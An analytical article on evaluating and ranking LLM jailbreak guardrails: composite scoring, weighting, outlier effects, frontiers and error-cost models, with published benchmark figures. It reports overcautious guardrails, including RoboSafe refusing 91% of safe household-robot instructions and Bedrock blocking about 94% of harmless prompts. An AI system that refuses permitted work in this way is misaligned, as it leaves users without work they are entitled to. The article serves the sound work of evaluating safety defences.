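Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, has a mean ASR of 0.163. The lowest in the test is 0.135 and the highest 0.303, so its ASR score is 1 − 0.028/0.168, or 0.83. The composite is the plain average of the five scores. Here are six of the 13 guardrails, with composites recalculated from the published scores:

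| Guardrail | ASR | PGR | Delay | Memory | FPR | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard, after the model | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| SelfDefend (Intent) | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| WildGuard, after the model | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| GuardReasoner, after the model | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
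| GuardReasoner, before the model | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Prompt Guard ranks first, although it lets through 59.7% of attacks on average. GuardReasoner's input check has the lowest attack success rate but ranks last. Prompt Guard cut the attack success rate to zero for three of the nine attack methods and made little or no difference for the other six.

### Changing the weights

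A plain average has weights too. Security and efficiency each get two fifths of the total and utility gets one fifth, so GPU memory counts as much as wrongly blocked users. A bank might prefer to give half the weight to security and a quarter each to efficiency and utility, averaging the scores within each group. WildGuard's output check would then score

0.5 × (0.86 + 0.98)/2 + 0.25 × (0.74 + 0.41)/2 + 0.25 × 0.91 ≈ 0.83,

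and Prompt Guard would fall to second place with 0.79.

However, WildGuard's win depends on the PGR, which seems to count different things before and after the model. If the bank measures security by ASR alone and keeps the same group weights, Prompt Guard leads again with 0.89, followed by SelfDefend (Intent) with 0.82 and WildGuard with 0.80. The winner therefore depends on both the weights the bank chooses and whether it includes the PGR.

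### Ranks that depend on the other contestants

SmoothLLM has the highest ASR in the test. Without it, the highest ASR would be the perplexity filter's 0.239, and every ASR score except GuardReasoner's 1.00 would change. Prompt Guard's score would drop from 0.83 to 0.73, and the score for Llama Guard's output check would drop from 0.46 to 0.13. Llama Guard would still stop the same number of attacks, but it would fall from second place overall to fourth.

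Removing SmoothLLM has this effect because rescaling also determines how much the measures count relative to each other. One percentage point of ASR counts as much as about 1.3 points of FPR with SmoothLLM in the test, and about 2.1 points without it.

SmoothLLM has the highest ASR only because ActorAttack, strangely, succeeded more often with it than without a guardrail. Without that increase, the perplexity filter would have had the highest ASR and so set the scale. This one result out of 117 therefore put Llama Guard in second place.

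*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) traces this problem to a 1983 paper by Belton and Gear, who showed that adding an irrelevant option can reverse the order of the existing ones. The same problem affects other kinds of ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that including Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a leaderboard of language models moved six other models up by one to three places. A guardrail vendor could exploit this by choosing which weak competitors to include.

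The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* suggests considering treating outliers, for instance by replacing an extreme value with the next most extreme one. But its rule of thumb, a skewness above 2 or very high kurtosis, wouldn't flag SmoothLLM, because the 13 ASRs have a skewness of only about 0.9.

A better remedy is to fix the ends of the scale in advance. If the unguarded ASR of 0.237 counts as 0 and an ASR of zero counts as 1, GuardReasoner's input check scores 0.43 and Prompt Guard scores 0.31, regardless of which other guardrails are tested.

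A system with no guardrail would also be a useful baseline. It would score about 0.67 on the published scale because it would do very well on speed, memory use and false positive rate. That would put it ahead of seven of the 13 guardrails, including both versions of GuardReasoner.

### Minimum standards

A buyer can avoid weighing every measure against every other by first setting limits on some of them. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), for example, treats a latency limit, typically under 50 milliseconds, as a production requirement. A guardrail that takes two seconds fails that requirement, however low its false positive rate.

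Suppose the bank requires a mean ASR of at most 16% and an FPR of at most 5% in Wang and colleagues' test. Only the output checks of WildGuard and GuardReasoner qualify, and WildGuard is faster and uses less memory. Prompt Guard fails because its ASR is 16.3%. With an ASR limit of 17%, Prompt Guard would also qualify, and it is faster and uses less memory than the other two.

A difference of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance, so the bank shouldn't reject a guardrail over it without more testing. The bank should also set the limits before it sees the results, or somebody will be tempted to move them until their preferred guardrail passes.

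### Frontiers

Another approach is to discard a guardrail only if some other guardrail is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining guardrails form the frontier. This requires no weights, but it may not narrow the choice much. On the five SEU scores, it discards only one of the 13 guardrails, GradSafe, which Prompt Guard beats on all five.

Using fewer measures leaves fewer guardrails on the frontier. On ASR and FPR alone, only four remain, and Prompt Guard isn't one of them because WildGuard's output check does slightly better on both.

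Small tests can make a frontier look more certain than it is. *DreamGuard* (2026) compares guardrails for agents by a safety rate on 48 unsafe cases and a utility rate on 52 harmless ones. Only the unguarded agent and the paper's own guardrail, DreamGuard, are on the frontier. DreamGuard and the runner-up, TS-Guard, both have a utility rate of 90.4%. Their safety rates are 72.9% and 66.7%, a difference of only three cases, so a repeat of the test could well put TS-Guard on the frontier.

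### A price for each error

If the bank can estimate what errors cost, it can compare guardrails in money. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) provide usable error rates in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. Jev is a model that returns a probability for a judgment such as "this request is harmful". They placed it around a small Qwen model and tested three set-ups on 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The first had no guardrail. The second blocked prompts that Jev scored at 0.5 or higher. The third blocked only prompts scored at 0.9 or higher, and for scores from 0.3 up to 0.9 it let Qwen answer and then checked the response.

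Suppose the bank receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and each wrong refusal costs it $1. Ignoring running costs,

cost = harmful requests × share answered × cost of a miss + harmless requests × share refused × cost of a false alarm.

| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Cost if a miss costs $1,000 | Cost if a miss costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
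| No guardrail | 73.2% | 1.2% | $744,000 | $3,672,000 |
| Input check | 2.4% | 10.8% | $132,000 | $226,000 |
| Input check with selective output review | 5.6% | 4.0% | $96,000 | $318,000 |

All three set-ups are on the frontier, but the costs of a miss and a false alarm determine which is best for the bank. The plain input check is cheaper than the set-up with output review only if a miss costs more than about 2,100 times as much as a false alarm. If 10% of requests were harmful, the break-even ratio would be about 19. The bank therefore needs to know what share of its requests are harmful at least as well as it knows those costs.

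The dollar amounts depend on the accuracy of the error rates. The harmless prompts are meant to sound harmful, so the bank would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary requests. The study also counted any answer to a harmful prompt as a miss, but one of the researchers read 40 such answers from the unguarded model and found that six were safe.

The comparison also depends on the thresholds. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned both guardrail set-ups to refuse at most 4% of harmless prompts, output review helped only modestly, and the improvement was not consistent on held-out prompts. Most of the difference in the table may therefore come from the thresholds rather than the extra check.

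For harms that have no defensible price, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose in *RADE* to limit their probability first and then compare costs only among the systems that stay within the limits. They also want the cost of a failure to include the damage to everyone it affects. If the operator were a bank that counted only its own refunds and fines, a fraud script that emptied a stranger's account at another bank would cost it nothing. Abbas and colleagues therefore argue that the operator shouldn't set the prices and limits alone and should at least publish them with its reasons.

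### Is there a free lunch?

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, put forward the hypothesis that reducing the risk from harmful content necessarily makes a system less useful or less usable, for example through false alarms or delay. They tested 22 configurations on five sets of harmless prompts and five sets of attacks. These are averages over the sets for some of them:

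| Guardrail | F1, harmless prompts | F1, attacks | Latency on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short instructions | 0.97 | 0.79 | 1.0 s |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.5 s |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.96 | 0.85 | 4.8 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, short instructions | 0.94 | 0.87 | 2.2 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.93 | 0.92 | 8.6 s |
| Azure | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.07 s |
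| Enkrypt AI's API | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 s |

Claude's results fit the hypothesis. Reasoning made it better at recognizing attacks, slightly worse on harmless prompts and four times slower. With GPT-4o, though, reasoning took three times as long as detailed instructions and did no better on either kind of prompt. An operator using GPT-4o could therefore switch from reasoning to detailed instructions without doing worse on any of these measures. Trade-offs are unavoidable only for guardrails on the frontier.

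Enkrypt AI's guardrail comes close to avoiding these trade-offs. It has the highest average score on attacks of all 22 configurations, is one of the fastest and does well on harmless prompts. But the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, and they assembled two of the five attack sets for this study, so an independent test would be more convincing. Results from 22 configurations can show which trade-offs exist among current products, but they can't rule out a better product in the future.

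Azure's results show why a test needs both harmless prompts and attacks. Azure scored a perfect 1.000 on PHTest's harmless prompts but 0.010 on SAGE, one of the attack sets.

F1 also makes false alarms look rarer than they are. If a set contains only harmless prompts and the guardrail allows a share s of them, the weighted F1 used here is 2s/(1 + s). Enkrypt AI's score of 0.920 on PHTest therefore corresponds to an FPR of about 15%. Amazon's Bedrock scored 0.112 on a collection of popular ChatGPT prompts, so it blocked about 94% of them.

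### Guarding a household robot

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails in twelve configurations on a simulated household agent. The agent received 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones disguised with five kinds of attack. For defense, the paper measured the bypass rate (how often the guardrail failed to intervene on an unsafe instruction) and how often the harm happened in the simulator. For usability, it measured the FPR and the share of safe tasks the agent completed. It also measured the latency ratio, which is the time per task with the guardrail divided by the time without it.

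These are results for three guardrails, with GPT-4o planning the agent's actions:

| Guardrail | Bypass rate | Harm carried out | FPR | Safe tasks completed | Latency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | | 64.8% | 1.00 |
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% | 1.03 |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 4.45 |

RoboSafe has the best defense of all twelve configurations, but it blocks nearly everything. It intervened on 92.8% of unsafe instructions and 91.0% of safe ones, whereas the text-only version of Llama Guard that checks instructions before planning intervened on 60.0% and 2.7%. The researchers attribute RoboSafe's strong defense to its checking each action just before the agent carries it out, but its high intervention rate on all instructions is a simpler explanation.

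The bypass rate is harder to interpret for RoboGuard, which can make the agent produce a new plan. Its bypass rate was 82.1%, which suggests it intervened in only about 18% of unsafe cases, yet harm fell by 24 percentage points. Perhaps the bypass rate includes cases where RoboGuard rejected the first plan and then let a revised one through.

The benchmark's leaderboard averages the five measures but applies SEU's kind of rescaling only to latency. The other four are already percentages, so they keep their scale and don't change when a guardrail is added to or removed from the comparison. Usability gets two fifths of the weight, twice as much as in SEU. RoboSafe comes last with about 0.41, while an agent with no guardrail would score about 0.63.

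The latency scores have the same weakness as SEU's. With GPT-4o as the planning model, a guardrail called MADRA had a latency ratio of 2.67 and would score 0.51. With DeepSeek-V3.2, its ratio worsened to 4.70, but its score would improve to 0.81 because RoboSafe's ratio had risen to 20.40, which widened the scale. The overall ranking was still the same with both planning models, which is some evidence that the order doesn't depend on small differences.

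### Should ratings count?

Neither leaderboard includes transparency, adaptability or ease of deployment. The argument for adding them is that a composite score gives any property it omits a weight of zero. A bank that has to explain its refusals to a regulator cares more about explanations than about a few gigabytes of memory. If the formula includes the rating and its weight, other people can at least see and dispute them.

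A yes-or-no property can have a disproportionately large effect on a composite score. If Wang and colleagues added "explainable" as a sixth SEU measure, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, a yes would add 0.17 to a guardrail's composite. Suppose Llama Guard's input check, in seventh place, got a yes because it names a hazard category, and Prompt Guard, in first place, got a no. Llama Guard would rise from 0.65 to 0.71 and overtake Prompt Guard, which would fall from 0.83 to 0.69.

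The distances between grades such as low, medium and high are also unknown. Similarly, Abbas and colleagues refuse to add severity scores to costs because the sum would have no meaningful unit.

It is usually better to keep ratings out of the average. If the bank needs explanations, it can make them a minimum standard and specify the evidence it will accept. It can list its other ratings beside the composite. If a property can be tested, as the Policy Shift Score tests whether a guardrail follows a changed policy, the bank can include the score in the average, provided the test suits its use.

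A buyer who still wants to include a three-step rating can check whether the numbers assigned to it affect the ranking. The buyer sets low to 0, high to 1 and medium to an unknown x between them. Each composite score changes linearly with x, so the buyer only needs to calculate the rankings at x = 0 and x = 1. If one guardrail beats another at both ends, it also does so at every value in between. If the order changes, the buyer should report both rankings.
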